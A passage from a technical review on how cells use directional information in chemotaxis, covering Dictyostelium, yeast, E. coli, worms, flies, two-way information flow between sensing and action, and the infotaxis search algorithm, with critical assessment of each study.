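A cell that has been crawling up a gradient for some time probably still has the source in front of it. A cell with the 45° spread would have an index of 0.73 if it kept going in the expected direction without sensing anything, so it needs new information only to do better than that. For very accurate responses, prior knowledge reduces the information needed by almost exactly the difference in entropy between the two distributions of source directions, which is 0.95 bits.

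Andrews and Iglesias simulated cells that started 100 micrometres from a source and crawled for 400 seconds at 10 micrometres per minute. Even a straight path to the source would have left them 33 micrometres away. Cells with no prior knowledge ended an average of 60 micrometres away when their responses were optimal for D = 0.2, and 45 micrometres away when they were optimal for D = 0.1. Cells with prior knowledge ended 40 and 37 micrometres away, respectively.

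The comparison overstates the benefit of prior knowledge. The simulated cells took their expected direction from the average of the last six source directions, covering about two minutes, which they knew without error. A real cell has to get that knowledge by sensing too, and the bit counts in the last column of the table leave out this earlier sensing. Also, when the source moved, the cells with prior knowledge kept heading towards its old position and turned gradually, while the others turned at once.

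The slime mould *Dictyostelium* behaves in both ways. About four hours after starvation begins, its cells are equally sensitive all around their edge and respond quickly to a new gradient. After crawling in one direction for longer, they become polarised, with a front that is more sensitive than the rest, and turn gradually. Andrews and Iglesias concluded that each behaviour is best for a different amount of prior knowledge.

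### How well the optimum fits *Dictyostelium*

The quantitative comparison uses local excitation, global inhibition (LEGI), a standard model of how these cells sense direction. Receptors at each point on the membrane produce a local activating signal and an inhibiting signal that spreads through the whole cell, so the cell responds where the concentration is above the average across the cell. The Hill coefficient describes how strongly the cell amplifies the difference. With a coefficient of 3, a 1% difference in the signal produces a roughly 3% difference in the response.

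Andrews and Iglesias found that the optimal response was best matched by a coefficient of 2.0 for D = 0.2 and 4.8 for D = 0.1. Earlier experiments on the lipids that mark a cell's front gave coefficients of 3.1 ± 0.89 for unpolarised *Dictyostelium* and 3.25 ± 2.0 for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. These values correspond to a D of about 0.15, an index of 0.7, and 0.83 bits of information. Andrews and Iglesias suggest that evolution has optimised the cells' signalling for this level of accuracy.

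The match is weaker evidence than it looks. For a source in an unknown direction, the model lay on the optimal curve at every Hill coefficient tested. Measuring the coefficient therefore shows where on the curve a cell would be if the model is right, but any other value would have looked just as optimal. The neutrophil figure is too uncertain to place a cell on the curve even roughly. Andrews and Iglesias also adjusted the model by subtracting the weakest signal around the cell before amplifying the rest. Without this step, the best fits needed coefficients above 20. Andrews and Iglesias cite experiments in which the rear of the cell did not respond, so the adjustment is reasonable, but it accounts for part of the agreement.

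### From receptors to movement

Fuller and colleagues (2010), in *External and internal constraints on eukaryotic chemotaxis*, measured how much directional information appears in the paths of crawling *Dictyostelium*. They used microfluidic devices to expose the cells to gradients of cyclic AMP (cAMP), the attractant that starving amoebae release to gather. The concentration rose exponentially across the device, so the relative difference in concentration between a cell's front and back was the same wherever it crawled. This let the team vary the steepness and the local concentration separately.

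Amselem, Theves and colleagues (2012), in *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis*, tracked cells in cAMP gradients that rose linearly from zero over about 320 micrometres. Raising the maximum concentration of such a gradient raises the background concentration but doesn't change the relative difference across a cell at any given position. The chemotactic index peaked at a gradient of about 0.1 nanomolar per micrometre, where the concentration in the middle of the chamber was 16 nanomolar. The peak probably reflects the concentration at which the receptors work best rather than an ideal steepness.

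Fuller and colleagues divided the path from gradient to movement in two. External information is what the pattern of occupied receptors carries about the gradient's direction, and internal information is what the cell's movement retains of the receptor pattern. Iglesias (2013), in *Systems Biology*, gives their formula for external information:

I ≈ N K L δ² / (16(K + L)²)

Here N is the number of receptors, L is the concentration at the centre of the cell, K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, and δ is the relative difference in concentration across the cell. The right-hand side has no units, so the formula doesn't show whether the answer is in bits or nats, but its derivation does. The gradient changes the expected number of occupied receptors at each point on the membrane, and random binding makes that number fluctuate. For weak signals, the information in nats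 is half the ratio of the variance due to the gradient to the variance due to random binding, added up around the cell. This gives exactly the formula's factor of 16, so the result is in nats and has to be multiplied by 1.44 to give bits.

*Dictyostelium* has roughly 70,000 cAMP receptors, and K is about 30 nanomolar. If a cell is at that concentration, with a 1% difference in concentration across its body, its front half has on average about 56 more occupied receptors than its back half, but chance alone makes this number vary by about 130. The formula gives 0.11 nats, or 0.16 bits, which allows an index of at most 0.33. For a cell 10 micrometres across, this gradient has a steepness of 1 per millimetre, more than twice that of the steepest gradient in which Mattingly and colleagues measured *E. coli*'s drift.

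At a difference of 5%, the information at the receptors is about 1.8 bits. The formula gives 3.9 bits, which is too high because the signal is too strong for its approximation. According to Iglesias, the information between the gradient and the cells' direction of movement peaked at only about 0.5 bits and stayed nearly constant for gradients steeper than about 5%. By the calculation behind the table, 0.5 bits allows an index of no more than 0.56. In steep gradients at moderate concentrations, therefore, most of the information at the receptors is lost inside the cell.

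In shallow gradients and at low concentrations, the receptors limit how much information the cell has about the gradient's direction. At 1 nanomolar, a 5% difference in concentration across the cell gives only about 0.5 bits at the receptors, roughly the most that the cell's movement carried. Fuller and colleagues concluded that the cell loses little information internally when the difference is below 5% and the concentration is below 10 nanomolar.

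That conclusion depends on how long the cell observes. The formula describes the receptors at one instant, but a crawling amoeba can average over a minute or more. *An Information Theoretic Framework for Eukaryotic Gradient Sensing* calculated how information about direction builds up in the receptors over time, and the result is consistent with measured response times. If a cell's movement carries as many bits as a single snapshot of its receptors, the cell may be using nearly all the information in one snapshot or only a small part of the information in many.

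*Signal processing in eukaryotic chemotaxis*, a conference abstract, reports a case where the snapshot calculation fails. *Dictyostelium* responded to gradients of folic acid as shallow as 0.2% across the cell, and the information it received exceeded the theoretical figure for its receptors. The abstract describes this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but the inequality is a theorem, so the calculation must have left out some information that reached the cells. The cells may have gained this information by averaging over time. They also secrete enzymes that break down folic acid, which may change the gradient they sense.

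The internal loss is also hard to locate. Fuller and colleagues calculated the information at the receptors and measured it in the tracks, but they didn't measure any signal in between. Andrews and Iglesias relied on lipid markers, which are an intermediate signal, but the marker data came from other cells in other gradients. Experimenters often make cells unpolarised with latrunculin A, a drug that disables the internal skeleton a cell needs for crawling, so the treated cells have no movement to compare with their signal. The difference between 0.83 bits for the markers and 0.5 bits for movement may therefore come from differences between the experiments rather than from information lost inside the cell. For the same reason, nobody can yet calculate separate efficiencies for sensing information and using it in these cells, as researchers have for *E. coli*.

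Pooling tracks from many cells adds another uncertainty. Amselem and colleagues fitted their tracks with an equation of motion in which the gradient affected the directed force but not the random part. Simulated cells reproduced the population's speeds and directions but varied less from one another than real cells did. Mixing good and poor navigators can only lower the measured information, so an average cell may carry more than 0.5 bits.

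### Why performance follows the signal-to-noise ratio

Doubling both the signal and the noise leaves an amoeba's estimated angle the same, so only the ratio between them affects the cell's heading. A stronger response therefore can't make up for errors in the heading. Endres argues that errors in a bacterium's drift can cancel out, but errors in an amoeba's heading do not.

*Control Parameter Description of Eukaryotic Chemotaxis* tested a theory in which this ratio alone determines how well *Dictyostelium* navigates, regardless of the concentration and steepness that produce it. The theory fitted the data well up to a ratio of about 1. Above that, noise further along the signalling pathway also mattered, which agrees with Fuller and colleagues' finding that internal losses dominate in steep gradients. Random crawling also limits performance, so Hu, Fuller and colleagues (2010), in *Phenomenological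 approach to eukaryotic chemotactic efficiency*, added spontaneous fluctuations in movement to the receptor noise when predicting how accurately cells would head up a gradient.

Licata derives the chemotactic index for an ideal cell, a sphere that absorbs every molecule touching it and notes where each one landed. In an earlier theory by Endres and Wingreen, the index of such a cell depends on a single number that acts as the squared signal-to-noise ratio. Licata's formula for it can be written as

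S = ¾nλ²

where n is the number of molecules absorbed during the averaging time and λ is the relative change in concentration over one cell radius. For weak signals the index is proportional to √S.

For a cell with a radius of 5 micrometres in 1 nanomolar cAMP, a 1% difference in concentration across its body gives a λ of 0.005. If cAMP diffuses at 300 square micrometres per second, the cell absorbs about 11,300 molecules per second. After one second, S is 0.21 and the index is about 0.45. After ten seconds, the index is about 0.88. A cell whose receptors release the molecules they catch would do worse, but the random arrival of molecules would still allow much better navigation than Fuller and colleagues observed, provided the cell averages for several seconds.

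Licata's main result is that S alone is not quite enough to describe the errors in a cell's estimate of the gradient. The earlier theory assumed that these errors have a bell-shaped distribution, but Licata shows that the distribution is slightly lopsided, by an amount that also depends on λ. The assumption holds when λ is much smaller than S. Since S contains n, this means the front of the cell must catch well over two more molecules than the back. In the example above, the average difference is about 85 after one second. Licata concludes that the simpler theory explained slime mould experiments partly because their gradients were shallow enough to meet this condition.

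### Yeast that grow towards a partner

Budding yeast can't crawl, but a cell ready to mate grows a projection towards a partner by following a pheromone gradient. Researchers measure its accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the projection and the gradient, which has the same scale as the chemotactic index. In *Information bounds on the accuracy of cell polarization*, Yi (2025) calculated the highest accuracy possible with the information at the cell's receptors and compared it with earlier experiments.

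Yeast places its growth machinery in a patch about 15° wide. According to Yi, positioning this patch correctly takes about 3.77 bits, far more than an amoeba needs to crawl with an index of 0.7. That figure applies only if every patch points precisely up the gradient, and real projections are often well off course. A narrow patch that forms in a random place contains no information about the gradient.

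Yi modelled the cell as a sphere with a radius of 2 micrometres and 10,000 receptors, each of them a separate noisy channel. Adding the channels gives the total information, and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm converts it into the highest possible average cosine. For one receptor, random binding produces a squared relative error of

2/(k c T(1 − p))

where k is the rate constant for binding, c is the concentration, T is the averaging time and p is the fraction of time the receptor is occupied. With Yi's default values this error is 0.025, almost 4,000 times the error from diffusion. Yeast accuracy is therefore limited by how slowly pheromone binds, unlike the accuracy of the ideal absorbing cell.

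In simulations, the estimated angle contained about 78.5% of the total information. Yi attributes the rest to the gradient's slope, but that is doubtful because the slope was fixed in each simulation. For weak signals, keeping the estimated angle but discarding the strength of the estimate, which indicates how reliable the angle is, preserves exactly π/4 of the information, or about 78.5%. Either interpretation gives nearly the same bound, because losing a fifth of a small amount of information lowers the highest possible cosine by only about a tenth.

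The experiments used a pheromone concentration of 20 nanomolar and slopes from 0.005% to 1.5% per micrometre, or 0.05 to 15 per millimetre. They are hard to compare with the bound because neither k nor T is well known. Published values of k range from 4,000 to 2 million per molar per second. An empty receptor catches a molecule in about 25 seconds at the highest value and about three and a half hours at the lowest, which is longer than the experiments lasted. For T, Yi considered 1,000 seconds, roughly the time the cell takes to gather its polarity proteins, and 10,000 seconds, about the length of the experiments.

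With the lowest published k, the cells were more accurate than the bound allows at every slope, even with the longer averaging time. Yi reasonably takes this as evidence against such slow binding. But of the values Yi tried, only 20 million per molar per second gave a bound near or above all four data points, and that is ten times the highest rate measured in yeast. Receptors in *Dictyostelium* and neutrophils bind that fast. Either yeast receptors bind faster than anyone has measured, or the model leaves out some of the information the cells use in the shallowest gradients. In steeper gradients and with faster binding in the model, the cells were less accurate than the bound, as expected, because the theory assumes no internal noise.

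Averaging for longer can make up for slow binding, but it delays mating. Yi found a similar trade-off in simulations of three polarisation mechanisms. The one that resisted noise best smoothed its input before amplifying it, and took 5.2 seconds to reach its peak, compared with 0.8 and 2.0 seconds for the others.

### Working backwards from behaviour to the goal

All these comparisons assume that the cell's goal is to maximize its average cosine. *Inferring the Chemotaxis Distortion Function from Cellular Decision Strategies* instead assumes that the cell's responses are already optimal and calculates the penalty that would make them so. Its method, an inverse of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, correctly recovered a known penalty in a model of cells deciding whether to self-destruct. The study then applied the method to chemotaxis, using responses simulated with the LEGI model rather than recorded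 decisions of living cells. The recovered penalty depended on the cell's internal state and was larger for cells with higher Hill coefficients.

The algorithm's first step shows why this is hard to interpret. In an optimal strategy, the probability of a response is proportional to q(θ_r) × e^(−βd), so taking the logarithm of observed probabilities gives only the product βd. One set of responses therefore can't show whether a cell with a higher Hill coefficient penalises errors more heavily (larger d) or has the same penalty and uses more bits to avoid them (larger β).

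The same step also makes almost any behaviour optimal for some penalty. In Andrews and Iglesias's version of the LEGI model without binding noise, the probability of responding at an angle θ from the gradient is proportional to (1 + cos θ)^h, where h is the Hill coefficient. This is exactly optimal for a penalty proportional to −ln(½(1 + cos θ)). If that penalty is scaled to match the cosine penalty for small errors, it is nearly three times as large at 150°, and it is infinite for a response in exactly the wrong direction, where the cosine penalty is still finite. Both penalties describe the model's behaviour well despite this difference.

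Showing that a cell is close to optimal for a chosen penalty is therefore weak evidence that evolution selected it for that goal. A stronger test would be to infer the penalty from the cell's behaviour in one environment and use it to predict behaviour in another, such as one where the source moves more or less often. If the penalty describes a real goal, it should stay the same while the cell's best response changes.

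## Two-way information flow in tracked and simulated navigators

The bounds on drift speed and accuracy start from the information a cell takes in, but the cell's movement also affects what it senses next. Two cells could take in information at the same rate and climb at different speeds if only one holds its heading long enough to benefit from what it has sensed. In the one-way speed bound, fixed swimming parameters account for this difference. Two preprints dated 30 July 2026 treat it as a second flow of information, from the cell's behaviour back to its senses.

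Das and ten Wolde solved equations for two idealised cells and tested the result in simulated *E. coli*. Chen and colleagues built a four-state model and applied it to recorded tracks of bacteria, worms and flies, and to software agents. Both groups conclude that performance depends on information flow in both directions, but they divide the loop at different points.

Das and ten Wolde measure the information flow from the concentration signal to the cell's internal signal, and from the internal signal to movement. Chen and colleagues, whose tracks do not show the internal signal, measure the flow from the concentration signal to the cell's run-or-tumble state, and from that state to the next concentration signal. The decision to tumble is therefore part of the action-to-sensing flow for Das and ten Wolde, but part of the sensing-to-action flow for Chen and colleagues.

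The mutant that tumbles at random, whatever it senses, has zero action-to-sensing flow by Das and ten Wolde's definition, because its internal signal does not affect its movement. By Chen and colleagues' definition the flow is positive, because tumbling still changes what the cell will sense. Conversely, a cell that changes direction as often while running as while tumbling has no action-to-sensing flow in Chen and colleagues' model, yet it can climb by running for longer when it faces up the gradient. Das and ten Wolde's cells cannot climb without an action-to-sensing flow.

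### Drift speed from two flows

In the temporal-sensing model of Das and ten Wolde, a cell moves along a line in a gradient of steepness g. Its internal signal f and velocity v follow

df/dt = −f/τ_f + G g v + noise

dv/dt = −v/τ_v + J f v + noise

Here G is the gain of the sensor, J is the strength of the response, and τ_f and τ_v are the times over which fluctuations in f and v fade. If the cell happens to move up the gradient, f rises and the term Jfv prolongs the movement, and if it happens to move down, f falls and the movement ends sooner. The cell's own random movement creates the signal, so the drift speed is proportional to the variance of that movement.

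For shallow gradients and weak responses, the result is

drift speed / σ = 4 × ρ/(1 + ρ) × √(I_sa × I_as)

where σ is the typical size of the velocity fluctuations in a cell that does not respond. I_sa is the sensing-to-action flow during one velocity memory time, τ_v. I_as is the action-to-sensing flow during one signal memory time, τ_f. The ratio ρ is τ_v/τ_f, so it is large when the internal signal keeps up with changes in velocity. The factor of 4 applies to information in nats and becomes 2.8 for information in bits.

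Doubling the drift speed takes four times as much of either flow alone, or twice as much of both. With I_as fixed, drift grows as the square root of the information sensed, as in the one-way speed bound. If both flows stay the same, drift also rises with ρ, because an internal signal with a long memory partly reflects headings the cell has since abandoned. But shortening the signal's memory without changing G or J would slow the cell down, because the signal would fade before it built up.

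If J is fixed, sensory noise does not affect the drift speed. More noise lowers I_sa and raises I_as by the same factor, so their product is unchanged. This agrees with Endres's argument that noise does not affect average drift for a response of fixed strength. It also means that a large action-to-sensing flow is not necessarily useful, because it includes any noise that the cell's response passes on to its movement.

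Das and ten Wolde derived these formulas with the help of two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, and verified them independently. The formulas agreed with exact numerical calculations for weak responses. In the model, stronger responses eventually produce runaway feedback between f and v. Real cells avoid this because neither quantity can grow without limit.

### When a stronger response hurts

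The spatial-sensing model is the one in which a cell has to stay near a peak in concentration, and its performance P is one divided by the variance of its position. At a distance x from the peak, the cell senses a gradient of −kx, where k is the curvature of the peak, and its internal signal pushes it back towards the centre. Das and ten Wolde solved this model exactly. They compare P with P₀, which is one divided by the square of the distance over which a cell that does not respond keeps its velocity. In shallow gradients, with information in nats,

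P/P₀ = I_sa × 2b/(1 + b²), where b = J τ_f √(D_f/D_v)

D_f and D_v are the strengths of the noise in the internal signal and in the velocity. The action-to-sensing flow depends only on b, which measures the strength of the response: I_as = ½(√(1 + b²) − 1).

The formula shows why a stronger response can reduce performance. The pull towards the peak is proportional to b, while the cell's random wandering grows as 1 + b², where 1 represents noise in the movement itself and b² represents sensory noise that the response adds. Performance is highest at b = 1, where the response adds as much noise as the movement already had, and I_as is about 0.30 bits. Doubling the response to b = 2 raises I_as to 0.89 bits but cuts performance by a fifth. At b = 10, I_as is 6.5 bits and performance is 80% below its maximum, because the cell's movement reproduces its internal signal faithfully, including the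 noise.

In steeper gradients, a strong response can also carry the cell past the peak before its internal signal catches up, so the same two information flows help the cell less unless the sensor is fast compared with the movement. If the response is too strong for the curvature, the cell in the model overshoots further each time and never settles.

Das and ten Wolde attribute the lack of a square root over I_sa in this formula to how the cell estimates the gradient, not to its goal. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the two models differ in both their goals and how they score them. Performance near the peak is defined as one over a squared distance. If it were one over the typical distance, it would grow as the square root of I_sa, as drift speed does. Halving the typical distance from a shallow peak takes four times the sensory information, as does doubling the drift speed.

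### The test in simulated *E. coli*

The idealised equations leave out much of what a bacterium does, so Das and ten Wolde also simulated *E. coli* with separate runs and tumbles, rotational diffusion and a tumble rate that cannot fall below zero. With their parameters, which came from earlier work, the sensing-to-action flow in a shallow gradient should be about 0.37g² bits per second with g in 1/mm, fairly close to the 0.22g² that Mattingly and colleagues measured in living cells.

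Das and ten Wolde varied the strength of the response in gradients of two steepnesses, computed both information flows from the simulated histories, and put them into the drift formula. The formula predicted the simulated drift speeds with no fitted or scaling parameters, as long as the gradient was shallow and the response weak. This is good evidence that the formula holds even when the simulation includes details that its derivation left out. It is not yet evidence about living cells. Das and ten Wolde also made the test simpler by choosing a value of rotational diffusion, within the natural range, at which velocity has a single memory time.

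As responses grew stronger, drift rose to a peak and then fell. It was highest when the action-to-sensing flow was around 4 nats, or 5.8 bits, during the signal's memory time of ten seconds. That is about 0.6 bits per second, far more than the few hundredths of a bit per second that a cell senses in a shallow gradient. Most of the flow must therefore be noise passing from the internal signal to the movement. The optimum is about 20 times the 0.30 bits of the spatial model, so although an optimum may exist in general, its value differs between models.

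Researchers disagree over whether noise limits *E. coli*. When Das and ten Wolde reduced the sensory noise in the simulations, the best response became stronger, while the best action-to-sensing flow stayed the same. This supports the view that noise limits the cell's response.

Cells with more information flowing between sensing and movement do not always climb a gradient faster. In an earlier conference talk, *Utility of information in chemotaxis*, Das and ten Wolde reported that simulated *E. coli* had the highest drift speed at different behavioural settings from those that gave the highest mutual information rate. Clausznitzer and colleagues had found that the two maxima coincide, but their analysis used single readings of the pathway and left out feedback from movement.

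### Equal performance from different mixes

In the four-state model of Chen and colleagues (running or tumbling, facing up or down), a tumbling cell switches between up and down at a rate λ, and a running cell does so at a lower rate, αλ. If α is close to 1, a running cell keeps its direction only slightly longer than a tumbling one. A running cell starts to tumble at a higher rate when it faces down than when it faces up. Performance is the fraction of time spent running up minus the fraction spent running down.

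Very different cells can perform equally well in this model. Suppose that λ is 1, with the average tumble as the unit of time, and compare two cells using Chen and colleagues' formulas:

| | Steady cell | Reactive cell |
|---|---|---|
| Turning rate in runs, relative to tumbles (α) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Tumble rate facing down, relative to facing up | 4 times | 21 times |
| Sensing-to-action flow (bits per average tumble) | 0.16 | 0.71 |
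| Action-to-sensing flow (bits per average tumble) | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Performance | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The steady cell responds weakly but keeps a good heading for a long time. The reactive cell soon loses its heading but compensates by tumbling almost as soon as it faces the wrong way. Someone who measured only the sensing-to-action flow would expect the reactive cell to navigate much better.

For weak responses and values of α near 1, Chen and colleagues derived a predictor of performance,

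Φ = A√T(s→a) + B√(T(s→a) × T(a→s)) − C × T(s→a)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the cell's turning and tumbling rates. The first term is the square-root law of the one-way bound. The second contains the geometric mean of the two flows and is usually the largest. Every term is zero if nothing flows from sensing to action, so a cell cannot navigate by moving informatively and ignoring the result.

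Chen and colleagues tested several predictors of performance in the model over a wide range of parameters. R², the share of the variation in performance that a predictor accounts for, was about 0.95 for Φ, 0.9 for the geometric mean alone, 0.8 for the mutual information between signal and action, and 0.4 for the square root of the sensing-to-action flow. It was only 0.2 for entropy production, a measure of how far the system is from equilibrium.

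The low figure of 0.4 is consistent with the one-way speed bound because that bound includes the cell's swimming parameters. This comparison varied how well runs hold their direction but left it out of the one-way predictor. Near α = 1, the action-to-sensing flow is proportional to (1 − α)², so it mainly measures how much straighter runs are than tumbles. Its advantage is that researchers can estimate it from tracks without knowing how the animal turns.

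### Bacteria, worms and flies

Recorded tracks contain positions and velocities, so Chen and colleagues first had to reduce them to two actions and two signals. They described each moment by the speed and turning in a window of time around it, and set the window's length at the point where lengthening it further no longer made behaviour more predictable. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the moments into two classes, which corresponded to runs and tumbles in *E. coli*, gradual steering and sharp turns in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and walking and stopping in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. The two signals were up or down the gradient for bacteria and worms, and odour present or absent for flies.

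A single track contains too few changes of state to give a reliable information rate. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked the tracks by the fraction of time spent in one of the two actions, pooled neighbouring tracks in the ranking into groups of 20 to 50, and calculated one pair of flows and one performance value for each group. Small samples inflate estimates of information, so they repeated each calculation with less data and extrapolated the results to an infinite amount of data.

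The table shows how much the typical prediction error fell when the geometric mean was added to a predictor that contained only the square root of the sensing-to-action flow.

| Navigator | Recorded tracks | Groups or parameter sets | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state model | simulated | 16,000 | 75% |
| Detailed model of bacterial chemotaxis | simulated | 200 | 53% |
| Software agent trained to climb a gradient | simulated | 461 | 18% |
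| *E. coli* | over 5,000 hours | 70 | 12% |
| *C. elegans* | over 600 hours | 121 | 10.5% |
| *Drosophila* | over 13 hours | 104 | 8.7% |

In all three living species, adding the geometric mean improved the prediction enough to justify the extra term by a standard statistical criterion, but the improvement was much smaller than in the models. For the animals and bacteria, the added term explained about a fifth of the variation that the simpler predictor did not.

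The bacteria swam in a gradient of methyl-aspartate that rose from 0 to 4 millimolar over 10 millimetres. Chen and colleagues inferred flows of about 0.01 bits per second and noted that this matches the earlier measurements inside the cell. The steepness in the middle of the gradient was 0.2 per millimetre. At that steepness, the 2021 kinase measurements give 0.009 bits per second.

The match is less reassuring given the cells' drift speed. Chen and colleagues highlight two groups that drifted at 0.40 and 0.45 micrometres per second with different mixes of the two flows, as the model predicts. By the one-way speed law, a cell with a typical swimming pattern needs only about 0.001 bits per second about its current signal to drift that fast. If the sensing-to-action flow in these groups was near 0.01 bits per second, most of it did not help them climb the gradient. The estimate may instead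 be too high. Their behaviour was labelled using a window of about two seconds, which is longer than a typical run, so the labels may not pick out single runs and tumbles.

For worms, performance was the change in the concentration of butanone, an attractive odour, between the start and end of a track on an agar plate. For flies, it was the fraction of tracks that reached the source of a smoke plume. The fly result is the most independent test, because Chen and colleagues did not calculate success from the same two-state series as the flows. In bacteria, drift speed and the up-or-down signal both come from the cell's velocity, so some of the correlation is built in.

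Forming the groups by ranking tracks by the fraction of time spent tumbling creates a further difficulty, because that fraction could by itself produce a correlation between flow and performance. It affects both flows, and bacteria that tumble more are known to climb more slowly. The data show that, across groups with different habits, the two flows together track performance better than one flow does. To show that a change in either flow causes a change in performance, researchers would have to alter that flow, for example with mutants or by controlling the odour in response to the animal's movements. To show that Φ adds something beyond habits, they could compare groups that tumble equally often.

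In the fly tracks from an irregular plume, the sensing-to-action flow was strongest far downwind, where flies met odour unpredictably. The action-to-sensing flow was concentrated upwind near the plume's edges, where flies repeatedly left and re-entered the odour. A steady ribbon of odour produced a similar but weaker rise in the sensing-to-action flow downwind, so the way flies begin their search, rather than the irregular odour, may explain part of the pattern.

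### An agent choosing between two arms

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to a task without movement through space. In a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and receives rewards. Here the reward switched between +1 and −1 at rates that depended on the chosen arm. The agent learned a value for each combination of arm and reward, and used these values to set how readily it switched arms. A separate parameter controlled how closely its choices followed the learned values, from nearly random to nearly deterministic.

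When choices were nearly random, the sensing-to-action flow was small because rewards hardly affected what the agent did next. The action-to-sensing flow was large because the chosen arm strongly affected the next reward. As choices became more reliable, the sensing-to-action flow rose substantially and the action-to-sensing flow gradually fell. The geometric mean of the two flows rose with reward at first, but no longer did so consistently once choices became highly reliable.

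The fall in the action-to-sensing flow, which Chen and colleagues call surprising, probably follows from the definition of transfer entropy. This measure counts only what the action adds to a prediction based on the current reward. If the agent nearly always stays with an arm that gives a reward and leaves one that does not, its arm can be inferred from the reward. Its choices still affect its rewards just as strongly, but knowing the choice adds less to the prediction. A small action-to-sensing flow therefore does not show that an agent has little influence on what it senses.

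The four-state model also has an optimal action-to-sensing flow when runs hold their direction well, but for a different reason. With a weak response, this flow is greatest when the cell spends half its time tumbling. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, however, a cell with α = 0.1 and λ = 1 makes the best use of a small, fixed sensing-to-action flow by tumbling only about 17% of the time, giving up some action-to-sensing flow to spend more time moving. Chen and colleagues present their optimum as consistent with that of Das and ten Wolde, but performance falls past the optimum because of too much tumbling in the four-state model and too strong a response to noise in Das and ten Wolde's model.

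### One step or the whole history

The two groups also differ in how much of the past they include. Chen and colleagues use one-step transfer entropy, based only on the current signal and action, while Das and ten Wolde use the full histories.

*Stochastic thermodynamics of bipartite systems* (2014) derives that the one-step rate is an upper bound on the full-history rate. This holds when the current signal and action together contain everything that matters for what happens next. The past then cannot improve a prediction that uses both, but it can improve a prediction from the action alone, so using the whole past narrows the gap between the two predictions. The bound is not guaranteed for a cell with an internal memory. The chance that *E. coli* tumbles depends on several seconds of past concentrations, so the current signal captures only part of their effect, and the one-step rate can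 be lower or higher than the full-history rate.

Das and ten Wolde (2024), in *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling*, introduced an algorithm that calculates the full-history flow for any simulated system. It generates many possible histories of the variables left out of a prediction and weights them by how well they fit the variables included. Even in a simple system of two linearly coupled variables, the one-step formula can give a flow about 2.5 times the exact value.

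In the spatial-sensing model, the one-step sensing-to-action flow is correct only at the best response strength, and at a tenth of that strength it is five times too high. The one-step flow from the internal signal to the cell's position is infinite, because a single position does not reveal the cell's velocity, while its recent positions would. Das and ten Wolde also measured the flow to velocity, which is finite, but found no formula for performance in terms of one-step flows alone.

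Chen and colleagues checked their own model and found much smaller errors. The two methods differed by less than 10% in the range for which the researchers derived Φ. The action-to-sensing flows differed greatly only when runs were very persistent and the response was strong. The larger and smaller error estimates can both be right, because the size of the error depends on the model. The check supports using one-step flows in a four-state system without memory, but it does not show how large the error is for a worm or a fly.

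Reducing behaviour to two states introduces a separate error. Chen and colleagues expect it to lower the measured flows, because processing data cannot create information, which would make their values lower bounds. That reasoning holds for mutual information, but Das and ten Wolde showed that it can fail for transfer entropy when there is feedback. In their simulations, the flow from one variable to a copy of a second variable could be larger than the flow to the second variable itself, once the feedback was about as strong as the forward effect.

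The mutant that tumbles at random shows how this can happen. Suppose tracking software mislabels some of its tumbles. The record of concentrations reflects how the cell really moved, so it helps predict the next label, and the full-history calculation would give a flow from sensing to action even though the cell senses nothing. Chen and colleagues' one-step calculation avoids this error for bacteria, because such a cell is equally likely to face up or down the gradient whether it is running or tumbling. The same symmetry can't be assumed for the flies, whose chance of meeting odour may differ between walking and stopping, so the fly values are best read as estimates that could be too high or too low.

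Das and ten Wolde propose testing their theory on living cells. If the theory is right, cells, including mutants, with different sensor gains, noise levels and response strengths should all fall on a single curve relating performance to the two full-history flows. Researchers would need to record the internal signal and the movement of the same cell, which the 2021 experiment did not do, and to record them for long enough to estimate both flows.

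## Computed and trained navigators

Researchers who compute or train a navigator choose its goal, and can remove one source of information at a time and measure how much worse it navigates. With a living cell, they have to infer the goal from the cell's behaviour, and they can't easily remove its memory without disturbing its sensing.

### Infotaxis

A bacterium can climb a gradient because diffusion smooths out the attractant around it. In wind or flowing water, turbulence breaks an odour into patches, and an animal far from the source meets a patch only occasionally, with no gradient to follow in between. *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients* (Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman, 2007) proposed an algorithm for this situation. The searcher keeps a map of how likely the source is to be at each place, and always moves to where it expects its uncertainty about the source's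 location to fall most.

To update the map, the searcher must know how often it would meet odour at its present position for each possible source location. It multiplies the probability of each location by the chance that a source there would produce the number of hits it has just had, then rescales the map so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the source is equally likely to be near or far, and the searcher would expect 0.2 hits per step from a near source and 0.02 from a far one. A step without a hit lowers the probability of "near" to 45.5% and removes only 0.006 bits of uncertainty. A step with one hit instead raises it to 89% and removes about half a bit.

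For each possible move, the expected change in the entropy S of the map is

ΔS = −P S + (1 − P)(ρ₀ΔS₀ + ρ₁ΔS₁ + …)

Here P is the probability that the source is at the new place, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the probabilities of no hits and one hit there, and ΔS₀ and ΔS₁ are the resulting changes in entropy. The first term favours places where the source probably is, because finding it removes all the uncertainty. The second favours places where the next observation would be informative.

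Reducing uncertainty helps because each bit removed halves the minimum average number of steps for a searcher that learns nothing more. That minimum is 2^S/e, where S is the uncertainty about the target's location in bits. The map in the simulations of Vergassola and colleagues had 512 × 512 sites. If all are equally likely to hold the target, S is 18 bits and the minimum is about 96,000 steps. Infotactic searchers that started up to about 100 sites away took no more than roughly 1,200 time units on average, because they gathered information on the way. At large distances their search time grew in proportion to the distance, whereas the time needed to average out the noise in a concentration gradient would have grown exponentially.

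The algorithm needs a lot of memory and computation. The searcher stores 262,144 probabilities, and at each step it compares five moves (one site in any of four directions, or staying put). If it considers up to two hits for each move, it must calculate about four million new probabilities per step. It also has to know exactly where it is on the map. Vergassola and colleagues found it hard to imagine a single cell doing this.

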